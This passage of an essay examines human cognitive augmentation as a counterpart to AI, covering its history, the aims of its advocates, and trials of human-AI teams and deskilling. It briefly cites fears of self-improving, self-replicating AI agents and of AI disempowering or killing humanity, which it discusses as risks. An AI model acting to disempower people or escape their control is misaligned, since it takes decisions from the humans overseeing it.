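# Human cognitive augmentation as a counterpart to machine intelligence, and how to keep it under human control

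## What human augmentation is and what people want from it

Human cognitive augmentation means increasing what people can perceive, remember, work out or do. Methods range from pencils and software to drugs, gene editing and devices that connect the brain to a computer. Most work on it serves ordinary purposes such as medicine or office work. Some technologists, however, propose it as an answer to artificial intelligence. They argue that if machines are going to outdo people at thinking, people should become better at thinking too. Their proposals differ considerably in purpose, and some of the differences date from the first years of computing.

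### Machines that think and machines that help people think

In the 1950s, one research programme tried to build machines that think, and another tried to build machines that make people better at thinking. Alan Turing proposed his "imitation game" as a test for thinking machines in 1950, and John McCarthy and others named the first programme's field "artificial intelligence" in 1955. The two programmes were closer than their later history suggests, and a founding paper of the second appeared in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, a collection McCarthy edited with Claude Shannon.

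W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wrote that paper. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, began with muscle. When the Romans had a job that needed great strength, they looked for a stronger slave, and perhaps thought of breeding one. The real gain came much later, from engines. A workman of Ashby's day commanded a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio for thought, Ashby wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. (Nobody should take the number literally, since IQ ranks people against one another, but the analogy does not depend on it.)

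Ashby said that such a device would amplify selection. Producing answers is easy, because a long enough random sequence contains all of them. He gave the example of an equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from about 50, which makes roughly 2^73 possible strings. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in one cubic centimetre of air spell out the right string, in code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they also spell out all the wrong strings, so the right one still has to be selected.

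Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a person can delegate it. Suppose Ashby knows of two plumbers and picks one, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Ashby's one bit of selection has led to 15.6 bits of selection by someone else. He wanted a machine to do the secretary's part. People would state conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and the machine would try different arrangements of society until it found one that met them. He had already built a toy version, the Homeostat, which tried random settings from about 300,000 possibilities until four needles came to rest at the centre of their dials.

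The computer scientist Ron Fulbright sketches this history in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (2022). He groups Ashby with the other pioneers and remarks that in their schemes "the human does all of the thinking". This seems wrong for Ashby, because his user picks the goal and the machine does nearly all of the selecting, which is what Ashby thought intelligence consists of. Such an amplifier is hard to distinguish from an AI system that takes instructions.

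Fulbright's remark fits J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, much better. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership between people and computers to that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and the computer does the routine work in between. His evidence was a log of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once spent several hours converting six experiments on the intelligibility of speech to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. The log covered only one person, as Licklider admitted. Perhaps more interestingly,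 he also observed that his choice of problems had depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider also described how such a partnership can go wrong. In some large military control systems of his day, engineers had automated whatever they could and left people to do the rest, so the operators were there "more to help than to be helped". He called these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis. A designer who sets out to augment people can end up building one of these machines instead.

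Licklider did not expect symbiosis to last, either. He thought machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but that there would first be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be 10 or 500. The geometry program he cited as the state of the art worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. It is now unclear how much of the interim is left, which matters to anyone who wants augmentation for Licklider's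 reasons.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had the broadest conception of the three. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, in 1951 he imagined people working at display screens inside a vast space of shared information. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines its subject as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He included faster and better solutions, as well as solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble, but excluded "isolated clever tricks".

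Engelbart's central claim is that nobody tackles a complex problem directly. Minds and hands can take only small steps, and culture supplies the means of breaking a large problem into steps of that size. He sorted these means into four classes:

- artifacts, the physical objects with which people handle things and symbols;
- language, meaning the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them;
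- methodology, the procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work on a problem;
- training, which brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they work.

The aim is therefore to improve the whole system of a trained person with artifacts, language and methodology. A change in one part calls for changes in the others, because a new tool allows a new method, and the new method needs new terms and practice. Engelbart illustrated this with an imagined architect at a three-foot screen, who works with a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, adds walls and floors, and keeps lists of specifications that grow into a record of his reasoning. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Another architect can load the finished design and the reasoning behind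 it, and continue the work.

Engelbart wanted to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to speed up the next ones, so he proposed starting with computer programmers. His laboratory demonstrated the results publicly in 1968, and Fulbright credits it and similar groups with the mouse, word processing and much else that office workers now take for granted. Engelbart's framework implies that new devices are hard to evaluate. People who try a device for an afternoon may show no benefit because they lack the method and the practice, but if the trial includes a month of training, evaluators may mistake the effect of the training for the effect of the device.

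### The terms

*Cognitive augmentation* here means a lasting or on-demand increase in what a person can perceive, remember, work out or do, compared with the same person without the aid being tested. For example, paper augments someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers on it but not in her head. The comparison removes only the aid being tested because, if Engelbart is right, language and schooling are aids too, so nobody is ever wholly unaided.

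A *brain-computer interface*, or BCI, is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. For example, an implant can let a paralysed woman move a cursor by trying to move her hand.

*Human-relative advantage* is how well people, with whatever augments them, perform compared with AI systems working without people. Suppose a radiologist misses ten tumours in a thousand scans when she works alone and six when she works with software. The software has augmented her, but if it misses only four when it works alone, she is still at a disadvantage. Next year's version may widen the gap even as her own score improves. Much of the confusion about augmentation comes from citing her improvement from ten misses to six as if it showed how she compares with the software working alone.

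*User control* is the augmented person's power to start, stop, inspect, correct and permanently leave the system. A man who types through an implant has it if he can switch the implant off, see what the software is about to send, change a wrong word, and give up the implant without being worse off than before he got it.

*Collective control* is the power of people and their institutions, rather than AI systems, to decide how augmentation develops and is used. A legislature exercises it when it decides whether employers may require implants. People can have user control without collective control. For example, every implant owner might have an off switch that always works, while an AI system decides what the next model will do and who gets it.

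### Four aims

**Restoring lost function.** The doctors and companies that run medical trials of BCIs want to give back speech, movement or the use of a computer to people who have lost them. They succeed if patients can do these things again, safely and for years, regardless of how capable AI systems are. These patients count as augmented under the definition above, but their results don't show what an implant would do for a healthy person. If a paralysed man becomes able to type as fast as his neighbour, the treatment is a complete medical success, but it doesn't show what the same implant would do for the neighbour, who can already use a keyboard. Companies have some reason to blur the difference between restoring lost function and enhancing healthy people. The mission of Neuralink, the brain-implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, is to restore autonomy to people with medical needs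 today and "unlock human potential tomorrow", as quoted in *Humanity 2.0*, an article on the company's first human implant.

**Keeping pace with AI by joining with it.** Musk has described the long-run purpose of Neuralink as a kind of symbiosis with AI. He argues that people exchange information with computers too slowly, though some neuroscientists dispute this. In Licklider's earlier version of symbiosis, people and computers each did what they were good at, and people could stay as they were. Musk wants to change people so that they don't fall behind.

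Trent McConaghy, a technologist who works on AI and blockchains, has given this aim a name, bci/acc, short for accelerating brain-computer interfaces. In the slides for *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* he sets out two lines of development, one from AI to AI superintelligence and one from humans to human superintelligence. The first will go on, he expects, because market forces keep driving up the computing power behind AI. His answer is therefore to speed up the second. In a longer talk, 

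McConaghy adds a line for software agents that run on blockchains without an owner. He also looks well beyond competition with AI, to people who "explore and reshape the cosmos". A probe at Voyager's speed would need 73,000 years to reach the nearest star, and he quotes the novelist Charles Stross on the folly of sending "canned primates". The travellers he has in mind presumably no longer have ordinary bodies, so a reader who wants to stay human in a familiar sense may not want what he calls success.

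This is the only aim whose target changes over time, because success is measured against AI systems. People with implants must do at least as well as AI systems without people, and must still do so after each new generation of AI.

**Keeping people as the ones who decide.** Buterin is the best-known holder of this aim, and he reached it by elimination. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, proposed "d/acc", a programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence, decentralisation and democracy over those that concentrate power. Superintelligent AI was the hard case for it. One response is to let a single global body build and control such an AI. Buterin doubted that people would trust any body with that, and ran nine polls on Twitter asking whether they would prefer a monopoly with a ten-year head start or a ten-year delay for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least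 two to one. (The polls were small, as he said, and the people who answer polls on Twitter choose themselves.)

Another response is to have many AIs that keep one another in check. Buterin knew from Ethereum how much work such a balance takes. It took a deliberate effort to reduce the share of the network running on one dominant program from above 70 per cent to under 45. He feared that an AI able to improve itself would pull ahead before anyone could make a similar effort. Even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs might leave people in the position of pets.

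That left tools that strengthen human thinking instead of replacing it. Buterin started with a modest example, image software that lets an artist and an AI revise a picture together, whereas most tools take one instruction and do the rest. Next came brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which could cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, then biological changes to the brain, and perhaps eventually uploading minds to computers. He thought this path might also be safer, because when humans give feedback at every step, there is less need for the AI to do the high-level planning by itself. He granted that some of these steps are irreversible, that the powerful might benefit most, and that a device that reads and writes minds is dangerous in the wrong hands. He therefore wanted a security-minded open-source movement, rather than closed companies, to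 lead the work.

This argument depends partly on people keeping pace with AI. Buterin turned to BCIs because he thought people using tools with their hands could not compete with an AI a thousand times faster. If BCIs cannot close that gap, his case for them weakens, but his case for tools that people steer is unaffected.

Buterin's later statements focus on how people can steer AI. In a 2025 post reported by BlockTempo, he contrasted AI as a new form of independent, self-replicating life with AI as "mecha suits for the human mind", and warned that building the first without the second risks permanent human disempowerment. He prefers models whose output a person can edit along the way, and would like a BCI that senses his emotional response while a model generates content, according to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*.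 In February 2026, ForkLog reported that Buterin had objected to a developer's announcement of an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. He said such agents raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" as AI grows stronger.

By November 2026 Buterin was arguing about collective control. The writer Scott Alexander had defended a "plan C", in which the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause at the brink, make their system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin replied that this amounts to a few people deciding for everyone because they are sure they are the good ones, though he said he had only medium confidence in his own view. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and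 oversight across borders.

This aim succeeds if people make the decisions that matter and could have made them differently. They don't need to outperform AI at every task, just as a minister doesn't need to be a better engineer than the engineers. It is harder to say how far this holds once the AI advisers are superhuman and nobody can check their work.

**Producing more capable people who can solve particular problems.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are AI safety researchers who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. They want human augmentation, but they answer "No" to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think smarter humans might still help humanity find a way out, and they call augmentation a wonderful area of research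 but no substitute for halting AI development.

The plan would succeed if a few hundred people became able enough to work out how to make a superintelligent AI safe, even if everyone else stayed the same and AI remained better at nearly everything. These people have to be ready before someone builds the dangerous system, which is one reason the halt comes first. The plan also uses an approach that Ashby thought was a dead end. He compared the search for exceptional minds to breeding stronger slaves, though he was not worried about what the amplifier might do.

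People often hold several of these aims together. *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) reproduces posts from December 2026 in which a researcher who goes by "vie" announced that they were resigning from OpenAI to work on "Coevolution". The researcher fears a future in which machines keep humans as if in a zoo, a worry about who decides. The proposed remedy is that people and AI "must grow together", which is the aim of keeping pace. The posts also call for people to make themselves smarter with neurotechnology before deciding whether to let AI improve itself, so that they decide more wisely. This is the hope for abler people. These last two aims require different plans. Growing together requires augmentation to match AI year after year, while a wiser decision requires it only once, but before the decision has to be made. Huffman, a software engineer, was sceptical and thought the difficulty lay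 in the details.

Anyone judging a proposal should therefore ask first which aim it serves, because the aim determines what counts as success. They should then ask how much better the same person does with the device than without it, on a task that matters for that aim, and whether another route would give the same gain sooner or at less risk. They should examine whether the hardware and software can deliver the gain only after answering those questions. Next, they should ask who can stop, correct and leave the system, and who decides how it develops. If the aim depends on human-relative advantage, they should ask last whether the gain will survive the next few generations of AI.

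## Testing whether a person is augmented

A tool should pass three comparisons before we say it augments people. The person should do better with the tool than without it, which is what augmentation means. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, since otherwise it would be simpler to let the AI do the work. After months of use, the person should do no worse without the tool than they did before they started using it. Many trials include only the first comparison, which is the easiest to pass.

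### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the coming year. Alone she gets 60 right, and an AI gets 85 right. When the AI shows her its answer and she makes the final choice, she gets 80 right. She gets 20 more right with the AI's help, so it has augmented her, and the company that sells it will presumably advertise that gain. But the pair gets 5 fewer right than the AI alone, which will matter to an employer who only wants good forecasts.

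The pair loses the 5 points when she overrules the AI, which is wrong on 15 questions. If she corrects 4 of those mistakes but changes 9 of its right answers to wrong ones, the pair scores 85 + 4 − 9 = 80. To beat the AI, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces, which is hard when the AI makes so few.

She could still be useful in principle. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she is right on about 60 per cent of the 15 questions it misses, or 9. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would score 94. Nobody always knows, but a pair could still score above 85 even when the person is much weaker than the AI. Researchers call it *synergy* when a pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

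Suppose that after a year with the AI she takes a similar test without it and gets 50, while the pair still scores 80. An evaluator who compares her current aided and unaided scores will report a gain of 30 points, up from 20, although nothing has improved. A tool that erodes its users' skill in this way therefore looks more helpful as they get worse, unless someone recorded how well they did before they had it.

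### Fulbright's augmentation factor

Fulbright, whose history of the field came up earlier, has tried to measure augmentation by how much of the thinking each partner does. In Fulbright (2022), *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation*, the unit is "cognitive work". He starts from structural complexity, ψ, which is roughly how hard it is for a person to learn a concept from a given set of examples. The cognitive work in a process is the change in complexity between what goes in and what comes out, plus the complexity of any intermediate results thrown away on the way:

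W = |ψ(out) − ψ(in)| + ψ(lost)

The augmentation factor is then the AI's cognitive work divided by the human's:

A⁺ = W(AI) / W(human)

A person working alone has a factor of 0. If a task takes 100 units of work and the person does 80 while the AI does 20, the factor is 0.25. It rises to 1 if they do half each, 9 if the person does 10 units, and 99 if the person does one. When the person does nothing, the formula divides by zero. Fulbright and Walters (2022) accept this in *Synthetic Expertise*, calling augmentation at that point a "senseless quantity to measure".

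The trouble starts well before that point, because the formula doesn't contain the quality of the result. Suppose the forecaster stops thinking and copies the AI's answers, so that she does one unit of work in a hundred. Her factor is 99 and her score is 85. Replace the AI with a bad one that gets 40 questions right, and let her copy that. Her factor is still 99, but she now does 20 points worse than she did alone. The factor measures substitution, meaning how much of the work has passed from the person to the machine, and not advantage. It could be useful for that, if anyone can measure cognitive work in practice. A factor that climbs month after month would warn an evaluator that the user is dropping out of the task. (AI copilots in brain interfaces raise the same problem, since the copilot can improve the score while the user does less.)

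Fulbright has also proposed measures based on results. In an experiment reported in *On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles* (Fulbright, 2023), 46 students suggested ways to stop broken clay targets from damaging the grass at a shooting range. The experimenters wanted ideas that changed the targets. Without hints, 27 per cent of the ideas did so, and with ten hints 47 per cent did, which Fulbright reports as a 74 per cent increase in "cognitive accuracy". But the experiment used hints in place of an AI, and Fulbright had picked them to push students towards the answer he preferred.

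The same article compares 58 dermatologists, who caught 86.6 per cent of melanomas, with a neural network that caught 95 per cent. It concludes that the doctors would have done better with the network, but nobody had tested them together. The forecaster also had a partner that was better than she was, and together they did worse than the partner alone.

In *Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?*, Fulbright and Morrison (2024) gave the shooting-range problem to 13 students with ChatGPT and 13 without, and the gain disappeared. Both groups favored changing the field over changing the targets by nearly four to one. ChatGPT also led some students to suggest gun safety lessons, which would not help the grass, an effect Fulbright and Morrison call "negative cognitive augmentation". The groups were tiny and the chatbot is now three years old, so the result is weak evidence about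 present systems, but it does show why the trial has to include a real AI.

### What happens when people and AI work together

Much of the evidence on synergy is now old. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, including only those that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

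On average, human-AI pairs showed augmentation, outperforming people working alone by 0.64. They did not show synergy, because they fell short of whichever partner performed better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The averages combine opposite results, depending on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the pair outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI, by 0.54. The people in that second group of experiments still did much better than when they worked alone (0.74), so the largest gains from augmentation tended to come from experiments where the AI would have done better without them.

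Two of the cases Vaccaro and colleagues discuss closely match the worked example. One research group studied both tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was equally accurate on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair minus person | Pair minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (invented example) | 60% | 85% | 80% | +20 | −5 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
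| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This seems plausible and fits the bird and hotel review examples, but it is a guess they made after seeing the results.

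The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 when they had to choose among fixed options. They gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as text or an image, but that figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Having the AI explain itself or state its confidence, which designers often hope will fix a bad partnership, made no measurable difference. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, giving each partner the part it did better. Their average gain was 0.22, but three experiments are far too few to show whether dividing tasks this way helps.

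Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular pair will do in 2026. The split by relative strength is more useful, and it weakens the case for augmentation as an answer to AI. When AI overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the group where pairs gained to the group where they lost, at least if people still make the final decision in each case.

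The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out. Adding an AI to a group of people helped, and so did adding a person to a group of AIs. Combining people and AI this way might also recover some of the forecaster's missing points between 85 and 94. However, the method improves the diagnosis without making any individual doctor better at diagnosing, and it was tested on written cases, which are much tidier than real patients.

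In AI-assisted colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and software marks possible polyps on the screen. The software can't steer the camera, so trials can't include a comparison with AI alone and can only compare doctors with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) by 8.1 percentage points. Results from ordinary practice are weaker. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of examinations without AI and 39.5 per cent with it. Experienced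 doctors went from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent, a change that could easily be chance.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a well-known trial of AI in programming between February and June 2025. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had substantially overestimated how much AI would help them, which is a reason not to rely on users' own impressions of a tool.

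The follow-up trial began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for 10 developers from the original trial and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one.

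An outside reanalysis gives this some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6 per cent speed-up over the whole sample and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People's own estimates are far higher. Respondents to a survey published in May (METR, 2026) judged that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, gave the lowest figures of any group. The survey measured value and the trials measured speed, so both could be right, but I would put much more weight on the trials if they had kept their unaided tasks.

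Neither trial measured AI doing the same tasks alone, so neither can show what a developer adds to a present-day coding agent.

The trials suggest that people still improve the result when they are better at the task than the AI, or when they make different mistakes and someone combines the answers. They also help by doing what the AI cannot, such as steering the camera. They make the result worse when the AI is clearly more accurate but they still make the final decision on every case. An employer can improve accuracy by letting the AI decide the routine cases, but this takes decisions away from people. Someone who wants augmentation to keep people in charge may not accept that.

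### Whether the skill survives

Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the software was used. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

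With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. The doctors had done no worse, and perhaps better, before they had AI, but anyone who looked only at the later period would have credited it with a gain of 2.9 points. This is a real case of the shrinking baseline in the forecaster example. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect explains part of the gain in the earlier randomised trials.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because nobody assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. The number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The records don't include how long doctors spent looking, so nobody can check whether they hurried. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could be regression to the mean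 (an unusually good spell tends to give way to an ordinary one). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

The Norwegian trial gives a contrary result. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before and 36.3 per cent after. Experienced doctors' rate fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent. Neither change was significant once the analysis allowed for differences among patients.

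The odds ratio, where 1 means no change, was 0.69 in the Polish study. In the Norwegian study it was 1.03 for inexperienced doctors (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though the Norwegian study counted polyps by size and the Polish study counted adenomas. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' last phase also came well over a year after their first, so ordinary practice may have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

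Both results may be correct. The Polish doctors were alternating between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. (Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so they don't come from rival groups.) If they are right, the doctors kept the skill but stopped paying full attention, and a patient who comes in on a day when the software is down might still get a less careful examination.

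Experienced doctors already have skills to lose, but other trials test whether AI stops people from learning skills in the first place.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the most cited experiment of this kind in a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test taken without it. The students with hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but did no better on the test than those without AI (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant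 do worse on tests*). Because the students were assigned at random, it is fairly safe to say that the chatbot caused the difference. But they missed some learning over six hours of lessons, which is different from losing a skill over months.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them was expected to know. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some of them spent over 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

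The developers' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole job finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their bugs took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Those who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the code scored 86 per cent. However, there were only 26 developers across six patterns of use, and they chose the patterns themselves, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked the best questions.

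Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found something similar with a coding agent. They had 54 students build a web game, either with an agent that edited the code for them or with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The agent's users built better games faster but knew much less about their own code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, most of their lead was gone. They still preferred the agent. Every student had some AI help, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have done with none.

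AI may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants in which people did better at mathematics and reading while they had AI. After losing it, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to quit.

By contrast, several trials have found that people learn more with AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys such experiments, including one by Fischer and colleagues in which 334 participants studied economics. Unrestricted AI tutoring raised their scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.34 standard deviations. Restricted access raised scores by 0.13, which could be due to chance. These results count against concluding from the Turkish trial that restrictions are what protects learning. In another trial in the survey,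 by Bassner and colleagues, AI improved people's work on the exercise but did not change how much they learned.

*StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI tutors and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Another randomised trial found that instructor-designed AI improved learning (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

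The most likely explanation is that AI helps when learners still do the part of the work that teaches them, and harms when it does that part for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that a competitive programmer who uses AI to practise more and one who uses it to avoid practice can submit equally good work. Yao followed 10,419 users of a practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to supervised contests that ban AI. The contests' qualifying rounds seem to admit programmers who use AI to practise more and keep out those who use it to avoid practice, though the data are observational. Employers and teachers who look only at AI-assisted work can't tell the two apart.

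None of these studies quite makes the comparison a buyer of augmentation needs. Most of the randomized trials lasted hours, while the colonoscopy studies lasted months but were not randomized. A better trial would randomly assign people to work with or without the tool for several months. It would test everyone without the tool at the start, at the end, and again some weeks after the users stopped using it. It would also test the AI alone on the same tasks. METR's experience suggests that recruiting people for the group without AI will be the hard part, and that researchers should start before the tool becomes popular.

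### If the tool is always there

One possible objection is that losing a skill is harmless if the tool is always available. Few people think that doing arithmetic on paper instead of in their heads has harmed them, and testing people without the tool may be a bit like testing them without the alphabet.

This reply is correct for some tools. Paper is cheap, anyone can make it, and it doesn't give wrong answers. AI systems differ in all three ways. Balepur and colleagues point out that programmers lose access during outages and can't always use AI on confidential work. A company can also change the price or the product. A user who can no longer work without it has little choice but to accept the change, so dependence is a problem of control as well as skill.

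The skill people lose may also be the one they need to check the tool. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and why. A person who can't do that can't supervise an AI that writes code. If the AI is accurate enough, human checking may well make the code worse, as it made the results worse with the hotel reviews. But then the person no longer contributes anything, which defeats the purpose of augmentation for anyone who wanted it to keep people making the decisions.

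The reply also assumes that users had the skill to begin with. The Polish doctors had decades of practice and might recover it in weeks, but a trainee who uses the software from the start may never learn it. A proposal for an augmentation should therefore state which skills users are likely to lose or never learn, and who will keep those skills in case the tool is wrong.

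## Choosing a route to greater human ability

Nearly all the trials so far have tested software, because people can already use it. Other routes would change the person with a pill, a current through the scalp, an implant, different genes, or a copy of the brain that runs on a computer. Anyone choosing between them should ask, for each, how it works, how large a gain anyone has shown in healthy people, how long it takes to work, how many people could have it, and whether they can undo it.

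AI tools are the standard that the other routes have to beat. They take over part of a task, with the mixed results already described. New users can benefit the same day, anyone with a phone can use them, and stopping is easy, though users may have lost some skills in the meantime. But the tools leave the brain largely unchanged, so people who want humans themselves to become more capable look to other routes.

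### Drugs and stimulation

Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil act on the chemical messengers that regulate alertness and attention. They work within hours and wear off within a day or so. They can help people who have attention disorders or who haven't slept. In healthy, rested adults, the average gain on laboratory tests is small and varies by type of test.

Non-invasive stimulation sends weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull to make brain cells more or less likely to fire. Its effects in healthy people are small and inconsistent, partly because the same setting delivers different doses to people with different skulls and brains. Participants who feel a tingle may also guess that they are getting the real treatment.

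Even a reliable gain on an attention test would not show that a method raises general intelligence. Someone who stays alert for longer gets more done but may not be able to solve harder problems than before. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that the hard part is finding any good reason to think a method raises general intelligence. Whoever finds one can probably develop the method into something powerful.

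Algernon's law also gives a general reason to expect little from a pill. As Benson-Tilsen (2024) describes it in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably brings no net benefit to survival and reproduction. A drug that turns an existing messenger up or down looks like a change evolution could have made. Benson-Tilsen lists loopholes in the law. Food is now plentiful, so people can support a brain that burns more energy. Engineers have metal wires and radio, which evolution didn't. And people may care more about being clever than about having many children.

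Benson-Tilsen moved from AI alignment to human enhancement because he thinks nobody alive can work out how to build a safe superintelligence. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the average in ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He dismisses smart drugs and brain training as "weaksauce" for that purpose. He thinks magnetic stimulation is probably no better, since it might clear away obstacles to thinking but wouldn't raise the best a person can do. These are judgements, and he labels the numbers in his summary table as made up. He also holds these methods to a standard that few other people need, since a surgeon on a night shift, for example, would welcome a small gain.

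### Memory prostheses

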